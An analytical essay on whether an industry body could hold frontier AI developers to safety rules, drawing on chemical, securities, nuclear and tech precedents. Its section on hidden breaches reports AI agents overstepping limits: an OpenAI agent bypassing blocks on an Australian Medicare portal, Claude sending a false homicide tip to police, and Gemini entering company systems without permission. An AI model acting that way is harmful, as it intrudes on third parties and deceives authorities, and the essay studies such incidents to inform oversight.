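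King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, because some do far more harm per tonne than others. They based the weights on the size of spill that triggers emergency rules, which is one pound for a very dangerous substance such as arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol. A pound of arsenic therefore counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally emit in each year, and measured how far each facility was above or below that amount. A firm's score was the average for its facilities, with more weight for the larger ones.

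Members were dirtier than non-members from the start. In 1990, firms were more likely to belong if they polluted more than similar firms or worked in a dirtier branch of the industry. So were large and well-known firms, which makes sense because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation.

After 1990, members of Responsible Care improved more slowly than non-members, relative to other firms in their own branch. The gap was small, about a ninth of the typical variation between firms. It was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself before and after it joined or left. Few firms joined or left in those years, so this stricter test had little data. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about saying that Responsible Care made its members worse, but they are more confident that it did not make them improve faster than non-members.

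They also looked at whether total emissions fell faster after the programme began. Their estimates imply the following changes in the yearly rate of reduction in 1990–1996, compared with earlier years.

| What they compared | Non-members | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 10.8 points faster | 1.7 points faster |
| Firms, each against its own past | 11.9 points faster | 1.1 points faster |
| Facilities | 13.1 points faster | 5.7 points faster |
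| Facilities, each against its own past | 19.3 points faster | 10.7 points faster |

The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a trade association could truthfully have advertised great progress under Responsible Care. Only the comparison with non-members shows that the programme may have had little to do with the reduction. Alternatively, King and Lenox suggest that the programme might have worked indirectly, by drawing public attention to the companies outside it, which then had to clean up.

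King and Lenox discuss several of their study's weaknesses. Members may have reported their emissions more honestly, which would make them look dirtier at the start. The analysis explains only a small part of why some firms improved more than others. It covers only emissions, but the codes also dealt with worker safety, transport and emergencies, and members may have done better on those.

### Which firms join, and what changed later

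Companies that pollute heavily have the most to gain from a respectable label, so they are the most likely to join a voluntary programme that gives them one without requiring much change. Economists call this adverse selection, and Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, lists it among the main obstacles to self-regulation. In a 2003 study of four trade-association programmes, Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash found that dirtier firms tended to be over-represented where there was no serious threat of expulsion. Four programmes is a small sample, but the result fits the theory, because a careless firm has less reason to join a programme that might publicly expel it.

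A long membership list is therefore weak evidence that an AI safety body is good. xAI signed the Seoul commitments but still released a model that exceeded the company's own limit on lying. A body that accepts everyone and expels nobody would give careless members the same badge as careful ones, making it harder for customers to tell them apart.

The chemical industry eventually changed its programme. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Terry Yosie of the renamed American Chemistry Council responded to the research by pointing out that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme required third-party checks. Chemical Processing, a trade magazine, later called the programme's "mandatory compliance and auditing features" remarkable, given that it may have started as a way to avoid regulation. Andrew King's *The Promise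 and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, written for the Tuck School of Business, cites a federal government report that credits his work with Lenox for directly helping to improve the programme.

King and Lenox's figures stop in 1996, so they can't show whether outside certification cut pollution. Certification solves part of the problem King and Lenox identified, because a company can no longer just assess itself. But an auditor who checks that a company has a management system may still learn little about how much the company pollutes.

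### FINRA and the brokers who must belong to it

FINRA, the Wall Street regulator that AI executives often mention, has the powers that Responsible Care lacked. It is a private corporation, but its rules have the force of law once the government's Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves them. FINRA took its present form in 2007. Its first chief executive, Mary Schapiro, had been a member of the SEC and left FINRA in 2009 to chair the SEC.

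In the nineteenth century, brokers could choose whether to join a stock exchange and accept its rules. Since 1983, federal law has required firms that deal in securities for customers to join a registered association, and FINRA is the only one, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire*. Expulsion from FINRA therefore amounts to expulsion from the industry, as Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) explains.

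FINRA investigates a suspected breach, prosecutes it and has its own hearing officers decide the case. A firm that loses can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. The penalties range from fines to a lifetime ban. The trading platform Tastytrade agreed to pay $850,000 after FINRA accused it of failing to check properly whether customers were getting good prices, as Law360's *FINRA Fines Tastytrade Over Best Execution Rule Compliance* reports. FINRA banned Eric Smith, who owned a brokerage through a holding company, for life and ordered him to repay investors more than $130,000.

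An accusation can hurt a firm before FINRA has proved anything. Boustead Securities and Sutter Securities, which sued FINRA in April 2026, allege that it told the Nasdaq exchange not to approve share sales that Boustead was handling. They also say that another company stopped processing Sutter's trades after FINRA published its complaint. These allegations are plausible, because a finding from a body that everyone in an industry must take seriously will affect a firm's business partners as well as the firm.

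FINRA can be slow, too. Frank Black and his North Carolina firm spent ten years fighting penalties of just over $70,000, according to the New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA Asks Fourth Circuit to Shutter FINRA's Illegal 'Private' Enforcement Regime* (2026). FINRA took four years to investigate and punish him, the SEC took another four to decide his appeal, and reconsidering part of the case took two more. The Alliance is an advocacy group that supports Black and wants a court to cancel the penalties, but by its own account the SEC was responsible for at least four of the ten years. Government supervision protects members from an unfair private body, but it adds another stage of review and more delay.

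### The court challenges to FINRA

FINRA's critics argue that no private company should have this much power. The American constitution lets a private body help regulate an industry only if an accountable government agency keeps the final say. Alpine Securities, a broker that FINRA tried to expel through a fast-track procedure, argued that if FINRA is private, Congress has given it too much government power. If FINRA is part of the government, Alpine argued, its hearing officers were not appointed as the constitution requires.

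In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington agreed with Alpine on one narrow point, that FINRA could not expel the firm until the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because an immediate expulsion would close the business before any public official had looked at the case. The court left the larger questions open. The Supreme Court declined to take the case on 2 June 2025, and on the same day FINRA proposed a rule requiring SEC review before any expulsion took effect. Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025) notes that the Court's refusal kept FINRA's structure intact but left room for future challenges.

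FINRA has won most of the rounds since then, though not always convincingly.

- In March 2026 another federal appeals court upheld the penalties against Smith. Bloomberg Law's *Finra Sanctions Upheld Against Consultant Seeking Jury Trial* (2026) reports that it did so on procedural grounds. Quinn Emanuel explain that Smith had failed to raise his constitutional arguments before the SEC, and that the judges thought he might otherwise have had a right to a jury. The court refused a full rehearing in July, according to Bantz (2026), in *6th Circ. Won't Rehear Mark Cuban-Backed FINRA Challenge*.
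- In April 2026 Judge Beryl Howell in Washington dismissed most of the remaining claims by Alpine and a second broker, as Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026) reports. Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality* adds that Howell considered FINRA a private organisation subject to SEC review and pointed to the firms' right of appeal.
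- In October 2026 a broker whom FINRA had penalised asked the Supreme Court to decide whether it may impose fines through its own hearings, according to Corso (2026), in *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement*.

Eric Murphy, one of the judges in Smith's case, raised a question for any industry that wants to copy FINRA. Brokers who freely joined an exchange could reasonably be said to have accepted its hearings, but it is less clear that Congress may make people give up a jury trial to work in their profession. This argument depends on compulsion, so it would have little force against a voluntary body like SAFA, but it would become relevant if the government adopted the second, compulsory stage of Hassabis's plan. The lawyers designing that stage could avoid Alpine's strongest complaint by having a public agency confirm any ban before it takes effect.

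FINRA's record of penalties shows that a private body can punish its own members. FINRA punishes hundreds of firms and brokers every year, according to the Alliance, one of its critics. The record doesn't show how much fraud FINRA prevents. As with INPO, every firm belongs, so there are no similar outsiders to compare the members with.

### Technology companies and terrorist content

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) is the body that most resembles the AI companies' own efforts. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded it in 2017, after Islamist extremists had spent several years using their services to recruit and to publicise killings. Israel Hayom's *Tech online anti terror group issues concern over Hamas content* (2024) reports that American and European governments had pressed the companies to act.

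GIFCT was a joint project of its founders for its first three years, then began operating as an independent organisation with its own staff in 2020. Its first executive director, Nicholas Rasmussen, had spent more than 27 years in the US government, including senior counterterrorism posts at the White House and in the intelligence services, according to GIFCT's *About Our Leadership*. Like Wilkinson at INPO, he knew the subject and had built his career outside the member companies. Naureen Chowdhury Fink now runs GIFCT.

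However, the founders kept control of the board, took turns chairing it and provided the operating budget. GIFCT has loosened this arrangement only recently. According to its *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026), GIFCT introduced compulsory membership fees in 2025, and its members elected Discord and Twitch to join Meta, Microsoft and YouTube on the board for 2026. In November 2026, GIFCT (2026) announced another elected seat. If the founders keep their three seats, they will hold half the board rather than a majority.

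GIFCT's main product is a shared database of digital fingerprints, which engineers call hashes. It works in a few steps:

1. A member finds a terrorist image or video on its service and computes a hash, a string of characters from which nobody can reconstruct the original.
2. If the material meets GIFCT's shared criteria, the member adds the hash to the database. It shares no information about the user.
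3. When somebody uploads a file to another member's service, that company computes the file's hash and looks for a match.
4. If it finds one, it reviews the file and decides what to do under its own rules.

At the end of 2025 the database held about 2.4 million hashes, which represented some 408,000 different items. Members had labelled 90,772 hashes as coming from a single event alone, the 2019 attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, which the killer broadcast live. GIFCT also alerts members during attacks so they can look out for new footage. It did this 14 times in 2025 and 35 times since 2019.

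GIFCT does this cheaply. It received about $3.8 million in 2025, little more than a third of the annual budget of CAISI, the government's small AI testing office, and its members' services have over 5 billion monthly users combined. Sharing hashes is also in each company's interest, because none of them wants to find the same video from scratch. In the terms used earlier, their situation is closer to an assurance game than to one where each is tempted to cheat.

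To join GIFCT, a company must ban terrorist activity in its published rules, let users report content and appeal against decisions, issue regular transparency reports and publicly commit to human rights. Staff help applicants meet these conditions, and as a result three companies published their first transparency reports in 2025. The conditions mostly concern policies and procedures, much like the codes of Responsible Care.

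No GIFCT member has to remove anything. *The terrorism database big platforms rely on*, a newsletter article from newpublic, criticised GIFCT for having no enforcement mechanism and no standard for how quickly companies should act. It added that membership can give a company an excuse, because the company can point to GIFCT when asked what it is doing about safety. GIFCT counts its hashes and alerts carefully, but these figures don't measure how much less terrorist material people see.

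GIFCT's dealings with Twitter, which Elon Musk bought in 2022 and renamed X, show what happens when a powerful member loses interest. Under Musk, X cut back its content moderation. In August 2024 Khaleej Times, citing The Sunday Times, reported that GIFCT members thought X's seat on the board was damaging the group's credibility, at a time when the Palestinian militant group Hamas was posting on X. Neither X nor GIFCT responded to requests for comment. X ended its membership in 2025, and GIFCT no longer lists it among the companies on its board. GIFCT says X left to concentrate on its own safety work.

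X lost access to the shared database, but it kept its users, and there was no official finding for its advertisers to read. A broker that left FINRA, by contrast, would have to close. GIFCT was also in a weak position to discipline X while X was one of the four companies that governed and financed it. SAFA would have the same problem with the three companies planning it if they wrote its rules, paid for it and sat on its board.

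GIFCT survived losing a founder, though. A record seven companies joined in 2025, including Anthropic and TikTok, and it had 44 members by November 2026. An information-sharing body can withstand the loss of a large member because the remaining companies still benefit from one another's hashes. A promise to delay dangerous products would be harder to maintain, since a company that left could take the others' customers.

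### Which features go with success?

| | INPO | Responsible Care, up to 1996 | FINRA | GIFCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must companies join? | In practice, to get insurance | Only to stay in the trade association | Yes, by law | No |
| Who checks them? | Visiting teams of experts | They check themselves | FINRA's staff | GIFCT reviews policies, and nobody checks removals |
| What can happen to a bad member? | Low ranking, higher premiums, referral to the NRC | Expulsion, never used | Fines, bans and expulsion | Little |
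| Which public authority stands behind it? | The NRC | None that enforced the codes | The SEC | None |
| What did it achieve? | Large safety gains, according to Rees | No faster improvement than non-members | Regular punishment, with an unknown effect on fraud | Wide sharing, with an unknown effect on what people see |

King thinks effective programmes have an outside force to discipline their members, such as campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and a clear and impartial way to judge compliance. He adds that they need a forum where members can agree on new rules as circumstances change. INPO had all three. In its early years, Responsible Care had meetings and some outside pressure, but no impartial way to judge compliance.

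Outside checks and government power seem most likely to explain the difference. But INPO and Responsible Care differ in nearly every row of the table, and in how much their members competed. If five features might matter and each is either present or absent, there are 32 possible combinations. Four bodies can cover at most four of them, so we can't tell from this comparison which feature INPO could have done without.

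The cases are also unrepresentative, because people write books about bodies that did surprisingly well and studies about famous ones that disappointed, while hundreds of forgettable trade codes get no attention. The outcomes aren't comparable either, since interviews, a pollution database and an annual report measure very different things. Government backing could also partly be a result of good behaviour rather than its cause, because a government may be more willing to support a private body in an industry that was already fairly orderly.

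King and Lenox warn that even their study, which covers thousands of facilities, is a single case. They tentatively suggest that penalties should come from "informed outsiders", people who know enough to judge a company and don't compete with it. This suggestion deserves more weight than the four histories alone would give it, because it agrees with the cheating model. SAFA's plans to support outside testing and certify auditors could supply these outsiders. The planners have not yet said who would act on the outsiders' findings, and at Peach Bottom it took more than two years for anyone to act.

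## How would a body of AI developers differ from other institutions for collective action?

Industry bodies are only one way for people with competing interests to hold one another to a rule. Villagers share pastures and irrigation canals, companies secretly agree on prices, and states sign treaties to limit weapons. Each group has to stop its members from taking advantage of one another's restraint, but under very different conditions.

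| | Village commons | Nuclear operators | Brokers | Price cartel | Arms-control treaty | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Dozens to thousands of households | Dozens of utilities | About 3,000 firms | Usually a handful | Two to about 190 states | Three to ten companies |
| Can others see a breach? | Usually, because neighbours are nearby | Yes, on plant visits | Often, in trading records | Open price cuts, but not secret discounts | Missiles yes, laboratories much less | Rarely |
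| Does one member's accident hurt all? | Yes, if it damages the resource | Yes | Somewhat | Rarely | Sometimes | Disputed |
| Cost of leaving | Loss of water or pasture | Loss of insurance | Loss of the business | Risk of a price war | Sanctions or an arms race | Low so far |
| Technical change | Slow | Slow | Moderate | Usually slow | Moderate | Very fast |
| Worst outcome | A ruined livelihood | A meltdown | A financial crisis | Lower profits for members | Nuclear war | Disputed, but possibly a global catastrophe |
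| Legal support | Often customary rights | A strong regulator | Compulsory membership | None, and usually illegal | International law, weakly enforced | None, and some antitrust risk |

These entries are rough, since each column covers a wide range of cases. In this table, AI developers look most like a price cartel, because they are few, can't easily check on one another, and can leave without losing much. A body of AI developers would therefore start with about as much hold over its members as a cartel has, but the harms it would try to prevent are closer in scale to those that arms-control treaties address. Its advantage over a cartel is that its purpose is lawful, so a government could decide to support it.

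### Ostrom's principles for a lasting commons

The village commons is the most encouraging of these institutions, because some have lasted for centuries with little help from a state. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that people who share a pasture will ruin it unless the government or private owners take control. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that this is often wrong. In Nepal, for example, farmers run irrigation systems built from mud, stone and trees. *Revisiting the Commons*, by Ostrom, Burger and colleagues, reports that land at the far end of these systems produces the equivalent of 2.4 full seasons of crops a year, compared with 1.8 on government systems with concrete and steel headworks.

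In a 1990 book, Ostrom proposed eight principles that long-lasting commons seemed to share. For AI developers, the shared resource would be something like the public's tolerance for risk, which each careless company reduces a little. An AI body could meet some of the principles more easily than others.

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends. An AI body can list its members, but it can't stop anybody else from training a model, so it would only partly meet this.
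2. The rules suit local conditions, and members' benefits are in proportion to what they contribute. The body could ask more of the developers with the most capable models, though it would have to keep revising what counts as capable.
3. Most people whom the rules affect can help to change them. SAFA would fail here if its three founders wrote rules that later applied to Meta, Cohere and the developers of open models.
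4. Monitors check the resource and its users, and they answer to the users. The body could do this only if members showed the monitors their unreleased models and internal records.
5. Penalties start small and grow with the number or seriousness of the breaches. This is easy to put in a rulebook, but SAFA's planners have not announced any penalties.
6. Members can settle disputes quickly and cheaply. The body could do this well. A referee might have settled within days whether OpenAI had followed its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex.
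7. The government doesn't challenge the members' right to make their own rules. President Trump wants the industry to police itself, but antitrust officials may object if rivals agree to slow down.
8. Small groups work within larger ones. Company boards, an industry body and national testing offices could form such layers, but no layer has power over both American and Chinese developers.

The body could set fair penalties and proportionate rules and settle disputes quickly on its own, but it would need outsiders' help with boundaries, legal freedom and foreign developers.

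Some of the principles also have better evidence than others. In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) reviewed 91 studies and recorded which principles were present in 77 cases. Many cases had no information on a given principle, so the numbers for each are small. The clearest result was for monitors who answer to the users or are users themselves. The resource was managed successfully in 27 of the 28 cases with such monitors and in 2 of the 10 without them. The difference was smaller for graduated penalties, with success in 13 of the 20 cases that had them and 4 of the 16 that didn't.

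These figures don't prove that adding monitors makes a commons succeed. Cox and colleagues cite a statistical study of 95 Indian forests in which guarded forests were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hire guards when a forest is already in trouble.

They also compare two forests in Nepal. In one, each household helped to pay for two guards, and the villagers supervised them. In the other, the local authorities paid the guards, the villagers had no say over them, and people began to take too much timber. The villagers were good supervisors because they would suffer if the forest disappeared. If an AI system causes a disaster, much of the harm falls on people who don't work for the developer, so auditors should answer to those people too, not only to the developers.

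The conditions under which a commons works are also mostly missing for AI. Dietz, Ostrom and Stern (2003), in *The Struggle to Govern the Commons*, list five that make one easier to govern:

- monitoring is cheap
- change is moderate
- people meet often and know one another
- it costs little to keep outsiders away
- users support enforcement

The only condition AI developers clearly meet is that they know one another, and their support for enforcement is untested. Dietz and colleagues note that few settings meet all five conditions, so a shared body could still work. But they also find that locally developed institutions often fail when change is rapid, and AI changes faster than fisheries do.

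Rapid change is a problem because people usually find good rules by trial and error. If one village ruins its pasture, other villages can learn from the mistake, and in the past its own villagers could move elsewhere. Ostrom and colleagues note that people who manage a global resource have nowhere to move to, and that past lessons become less useful as change speeds up. An AI body that can't risk learning from disasters would have to learn from smaller incidents, so it would need reports of them.

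### Breaches can stay hidden

Farmers can usually see when a neighbour takes too much water, but a developer that skips a safety test leaves no sign of this outside the company. Several incidents in 2026 showed that outsiders can miss even what a model does to their own computers.

On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending in an internal test got around the blocks on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and read files that weren't public. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026) reports that Sam Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September and didn't mention the breach. He may not have known about it.

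OpenAI told the Australian government about the breach on 10 September, in an email to a public mailbox for security tips that staff checked once a day. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days later. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent read patient records, and that it had spent the time between discovering the breach and reporting it "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The government's systems had also missed the breach, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that an investigation will look at why.

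On 18 July, a month after the Medicare breach, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had asked it to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators, and that the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October.

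*Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, from Tom's Hardware, counts 84 days from the breach to OpenAI's email. Anthropic took 81 days, but OpenAI hadn't noticed its own incident for roughly 54 days, and Anthropic for roughly 72. If a shared rule had required both companies to notify victims within three days of discovering an incident, Australia would have learned of the breach roughly 27 days earlier, and the Philadelphia police only six days earlier. A reporting deadline would help, but the body would also have to require its members to monitor their models in real time.

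Other incidents took longer to come out. On 18 September Google admitted that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems without permission during a safety test in May, according to Mynavi News. Anthropic began a review on 23 July that found incidents going back to April. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that Anthropic later found another from January, which it disclosed in September. Anthropic has since agreed to let METR independently investigate all four of its incidents.

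The companies deserve some credit for searching their records and reporting what they found. But these incidents were accidents, not deliberate breaches of a promise. A company that had deliberately skipped a test would have much less reason to search its records or publish the result. Nobody can count the incidents that companies have found but not disclosed, or have never found.

A body that punishes members for what they report could make this worse. Suppose reporting an incident would cost a company $10 million in fines and lost customers, and outsiders would have a one in ten chance of discovering it if the company stayed silent. The company would expect to lose less by hiding the incident unless being caught would cost more than $100 million. The body could reduce penalties for members that report promptly, or make discovery more likely by putting its own inspectors inside the companies.

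Without a common rule, each company decides for itself how long it can reasonably wait before disclosing an incident. OpenAI wrote that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents, as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. On 16 September it published a reporting framework and six cases. The Medicare breach wasn't among them, although OpenAI had emailed the Australian government six days earlier. Tom's Hardware explains that the framework puts incidents affecting third parties on a "Slow Track" for security reasons. Giving the owner of a system time to fix a hole is a good reason to delay telling the public, but not to delay telling the owner.

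### Does one company's accident hurt the others?

One AI developer's failure may affect the others, as the accident at Three Mile Island affected the other nuclear utilities. The Medicare breach involved only OpenAI, but Information Age reports that it gave the Australian government another reason to introduce an AI safety law in 2027, which would presumably apply to OpenAI's rivals too.

Other events have hurt only one company. June's export controls forced Anthropic to switch off two models, while its competitors faced no such order. Mark Zuckerberg's argument that trust sets AI products apart also implies that a company benefits from a rival's embarrassing accident.

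A simple calculation shows when each effect is stronger. Suppose a rival has an accident, and there is a probability r that it leads to new rules costing every developer L. Otherwise a developer gains G from customers who leave the rival. On average, the accident is bad for the developer if

rL > (1 − r)G

If the new rules would cost the developer ten times what it could gain in customers, it should worry about its rival's safety once r is above 9%. If they would cost only twice as much, r has to be above 33%. A nuclear utility with a regional monopoly had almost no customers to gain from an accident elsewhere, so it had reason to care about other utilities' safety even when r was small.

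Developers therefore have a stronger shared interest in preventing disasters than in preventing near misses. A near miss can even help competitors, because it may slow down the company that has it. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi quotes a report that OpenAI paused training of its Astra model for two weeks and put a larger training run on hold after its unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". The pause was responsible, but it gave OpenAI's rivals time to catch up. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a smaller lead makes the front runner less careful, so one company's caution could lead to less caution overall.

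A shared body could weaken this effect by having all members pause when one of them finds a problem that probably affects everyone's models. The members would have to agree to this before anyone knew whose model would have the problem, because afterwards the unaffected companies would have little reason to accept it.

### A prize that could end the game

Most self-regulation depends on members having to deal with one another for years. Ostrom and colleagues list an interest in the resource's future among the conditions for success. A farmer who steals water this summer will need the neighbours' help to repair the canal next spring, and no farmer can take the whole river and never have to farm again. A company that secretly undercuts a cartel still has to sell in the same market the next month.

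Future losses like these deter AI developers less if they believe that whoever builds the first self-improving AI will win the race permanently. An arms-control treaty is the closest comparison, because a state that secretly built a decisive weapon could also stop caring about the treaty. But a nuclear power can usually expect its enemy to survive a first strike with enough weapons to retaliate, so neither side can easily escape the consequences of striking first. AI developers have no obvious way to retaliate against a rival that has already won the race.

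Such a prize may not exist, because rivals may be able to copy the winner or a government may step in. But believing in it is enough to cause trouble. That belief could spread just when the body is most needed, because evidence that AI is improving itself quickly is also evidence that the race is nearly over.

One possible remedy is to share the prize. Suppose three equal companies compete for a prize of 90, so each can expect to win 30 on average. If one of them breaks its promises and raises its chance of winning from a third to a half, its expected winnings rise by 15. If the winner had to give half the prize to the two losers, cheating would add only 3.75. But a company far ahead of the others might not hand over the money. The companies could reduce that risk by buying shares in one another now, though antitrust authorities would probably dislike that even more than a joint safety body.

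### What an AI body has in its favour

A body of AI developers would have very few companies to persuade. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that international rules for frontier AI could focus on 5 to 10 large companies, because almost nobody else can afford to train such models. A global environmental treaty has to deal with nearly every country, and Ostrom and colleagues observe that requiring unanimous consent lets some governments hold out for special privileges. Three to ten companies can still have this problem, but they can all meet in person to negotiate.

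Their leaders also know one another and can move quickly when they want to. Altman answered Amodei's offer of access for evaluators the same day. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models for dangerous behaviour, and according to Anthropic, both relaxed some of their safety filters to make this possible. This is a modest version of Ostrom's fourth principle, in which users monitor one another. The models were already available to customers, so the exercise is weaker evidence that rivals would show each other something secret.

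The most unusual advantage is that developers depend on a few common suppliers. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. By comparison, each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. If a developer couldn't buy advanced chips or rent computing power without following the rules, leaving the body would badly hurt its business. Outsiders would also find it much harder to train a frontier model, which would help with the boundary problem in Ostrom's first principle.

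Suppliers could also help with monitoring. Belfield describes a proposal to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips in large data centres. A chip busy with an undeclared training run might not answer in time, so an auditor could notice the run without learning what the chip was computing. This would work for checking a promise not to start a large training run, but it wouldn't show whether a developer had tested a model properly. It would also have missed the Medicare agent and the Philadelphia tip, which needed very little computing power.

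Belfield envisions governments setting conditions on chips. A private body would find this harder. Nvidia earns money from every developer it supplies, so it has little reason to turn one away. If it refused to sell to a company at the request of rivals, that company could sue. Google designs its own AI chips and rents computing power to Anthropic, so it would be both a supplier and a competitor of the companies it helped to discipline.

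Suppliers' leverage may also weaken over time. Belfield assumes that better models will keep requiring much more computing power, and says his proposals would be much less compelling if more efficient methods appeared or developers could spread training across many small sites. A supplier also can't take back chips it has already sold, so companies that want to use their suppliers to enforce a promise would do better to agree on it before everyone has bought what they need.

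## Who should run the body?

The head of SAFA would have to rely mostly on credibility, and SAFA's planners have considered some famous people for the job. But people often credit leaders with results that had other causes, so it is easy to overestimate what a famous leader would achieve.

### Does the person in charge matter?

The broadest evidence comes from fishing. *Leadership, social capital and incentives promote successful fisheries* (Gutiérrez, Hilborn and Defeo, 2011) covers case studies of 130 fisheries in 44 countries that fishers and governments manage together. It records each fishery's features, such as quotas, protected areas or a respected local leader, and rates its ecological, economic and social success. Strong leadership contributed more to success than any other feature studied, ahead of quotas and social cohesion, while enforcement mattered less.

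This is less encouraging for a body with few penalties than it sounds. Whoever wrote up each fishery knew how it had turned out, and may have been quicker to describe a leader as inspiring if the fishery did well. Fishers may also respect a leader because the fish came back.

Kosfeld and Rustagi (2015), in *Leader Punishment and Cooperation in Groups*, dealt with part of this problem by measuring leaders' behavior separately from their groups' performance. They studied about 50 groups that manage shared forests in Ethiopia. Group members played a game in which they could cooperate or take advantage of each other, and the group's real leader, who wasn't playing, could then punish them. All the leaders faced the same situation, but some punished in ways that promoted equality and raised the group's total earnings. Others punished indiscriminately, so even people who had cooperated could lose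 money. The forests were in better condition where the leader cared about equality and efficiency, and in worse condition where the leader punished indiscriminately.

Cooperative villages may choose fairer leaders, so this doesn't prove that the leaders saved the trees. But it suggests that toughness alone is a poor qualification. Anyone choosing a head for SAFA should ask whom a candidate has punished, and for what.

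Whether a leader profits from punishing also seems to matter. The review article *Punishment* describes an experiment in Liberia where punishment by leaders increased cooperation only if they received a flat fee for the job, not if they profited from the punishment itself. A head of SAFA who owned shares in one member could profit from any penalty that held back that member's rivals, and the rivals would surely notice.

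The best test of whether people care how a leader got the job comes from Uganda, where Baldassarri and Grossman ran another version of the pool game (*Centralized sanctioning and legitimate authority promote cooperation in humans*, 2011). The players were 1,543 farmers from 50 producer cooperatives, according to F1000's *Legitimate authority?* (2011). In some groups, only one person, the monitor, could punish players who gave too little. Either the farmers elected the monitor or the experimenters chose one at random. Having a monitor increased cooperation, and Baldassarri and Grossman found that the farmers responded more to one they had elected.

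The elected monitors had the same powers as the random ones, so the difference came from how they got the job or from the kind of person who wins elections. The experiment didn't include monitors appointed by an outside authority or by a few powerful members, and SAFA's head is likely to be appointed in one of these ways. Still, developers will probably be less willing to listen to a head they had no part in choosing.

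People will also sometimes voluntarily hand over their power to punish. *Building the Leviathan* (Gross, Méder and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which players could transfer this power to somebody else. Groups in which everyone punished separately failed to stop free riding. Groups could sustain cooperation when members who cooperated but disliked punishing gave their power to members willing to punish. A developer that would never publicly accuse a rival might similarly be glad to let somebody else do so.

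However, Weber, Camerer and colleagues (2001), in *The Illusion of Leadership*, showed how easily people misjudge a leader. Their subjects played a game in which everyone does best if the whole group chooses the efficient action, but one person who holds back can lower the others' payoffs. Small groups nearly always coordinate on the efficient action, and large groups rarely do. After two or three rounds, the experimenters picked someone at random to make a speech urging the others to choose it. The small groups mostly succeeded and the large ones mostly failed, as they would have done anyway, but the players thought the small groups had better leaders. In a further experiment, large groups voted more often to replace their leader, even though voting to do so cost them a little money.

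In the earlier assurance game, too, the chance that every rival held back was about twice as high in a group the size of SAFA's as in one the size of the Accord's. So the head of a three-company SAFA could look twice as good as the head of a six-company body without being any better at the job. The same illusion may have affected the fisheries study, because its case studies relied on people's judgements about leaders. It can't explain the results in Uganda, which compared how farmers behaved under different monitors, not what they thought of the monitors.

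Leaders can also gain or lose credibility through the advice they give. Cooper, Hamman and Weber studied leaders who could recommend an investment to their followers but not impose it. The leaders sometimes passed up a chance to recommend an investment that might have been profitable, and followers were then more likely to take their later advice. Similarly, if the head of a safety body has told members several times that they needn't wait, they may be more willing to listen when a delay is really needed than if the head had called for one before every release.

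### A judge for baseball

Baseball's team owners hired their first commissioner because the public had stopped trusting the game. In 1920 a grand jury investigated claims that gamblers had paid members of the Chicago White Sox to lose the 1919 World Series to the Cincinnati Reds. A three-man commission had run professional baseball until 1920, and its chairman, Garry Herrmann, was also president of the Reds.

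In November 1920 the owners chose Kenesaw Mountain Landis, a federal judge in Chicago. He had become famous in 1907 for fining Standard Oil of Indiana more than $29 million, though a higher court threw out the fine. Landis insisted on very broad powers to act in the best interests of baseball, and the owners were desperate enough to agree and to give up their right to challenge him in court.

A jury acquitted the accused players on 2 August 1921, but Landis banned eight of them for life the next day. One of the eight, Buck Weaver, had apparently known about the plot without taking any money, and he spent years asking for reinstatement. The bans immediately showed that a star player could lose his career, but also how harsh a leader can be when nobody can overrule him.

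He was less independent than this makes him sound. In 1915 a rival league brought an antitrust case against the established leagues in his court. He delayed his decision until the two sides settled, which suited the owners who later hired him. He also remained a judge for more than a year after becoming commissioner, and resigned from the court only after members of Congress and the American Bar Association criticised him for holding both jobs.

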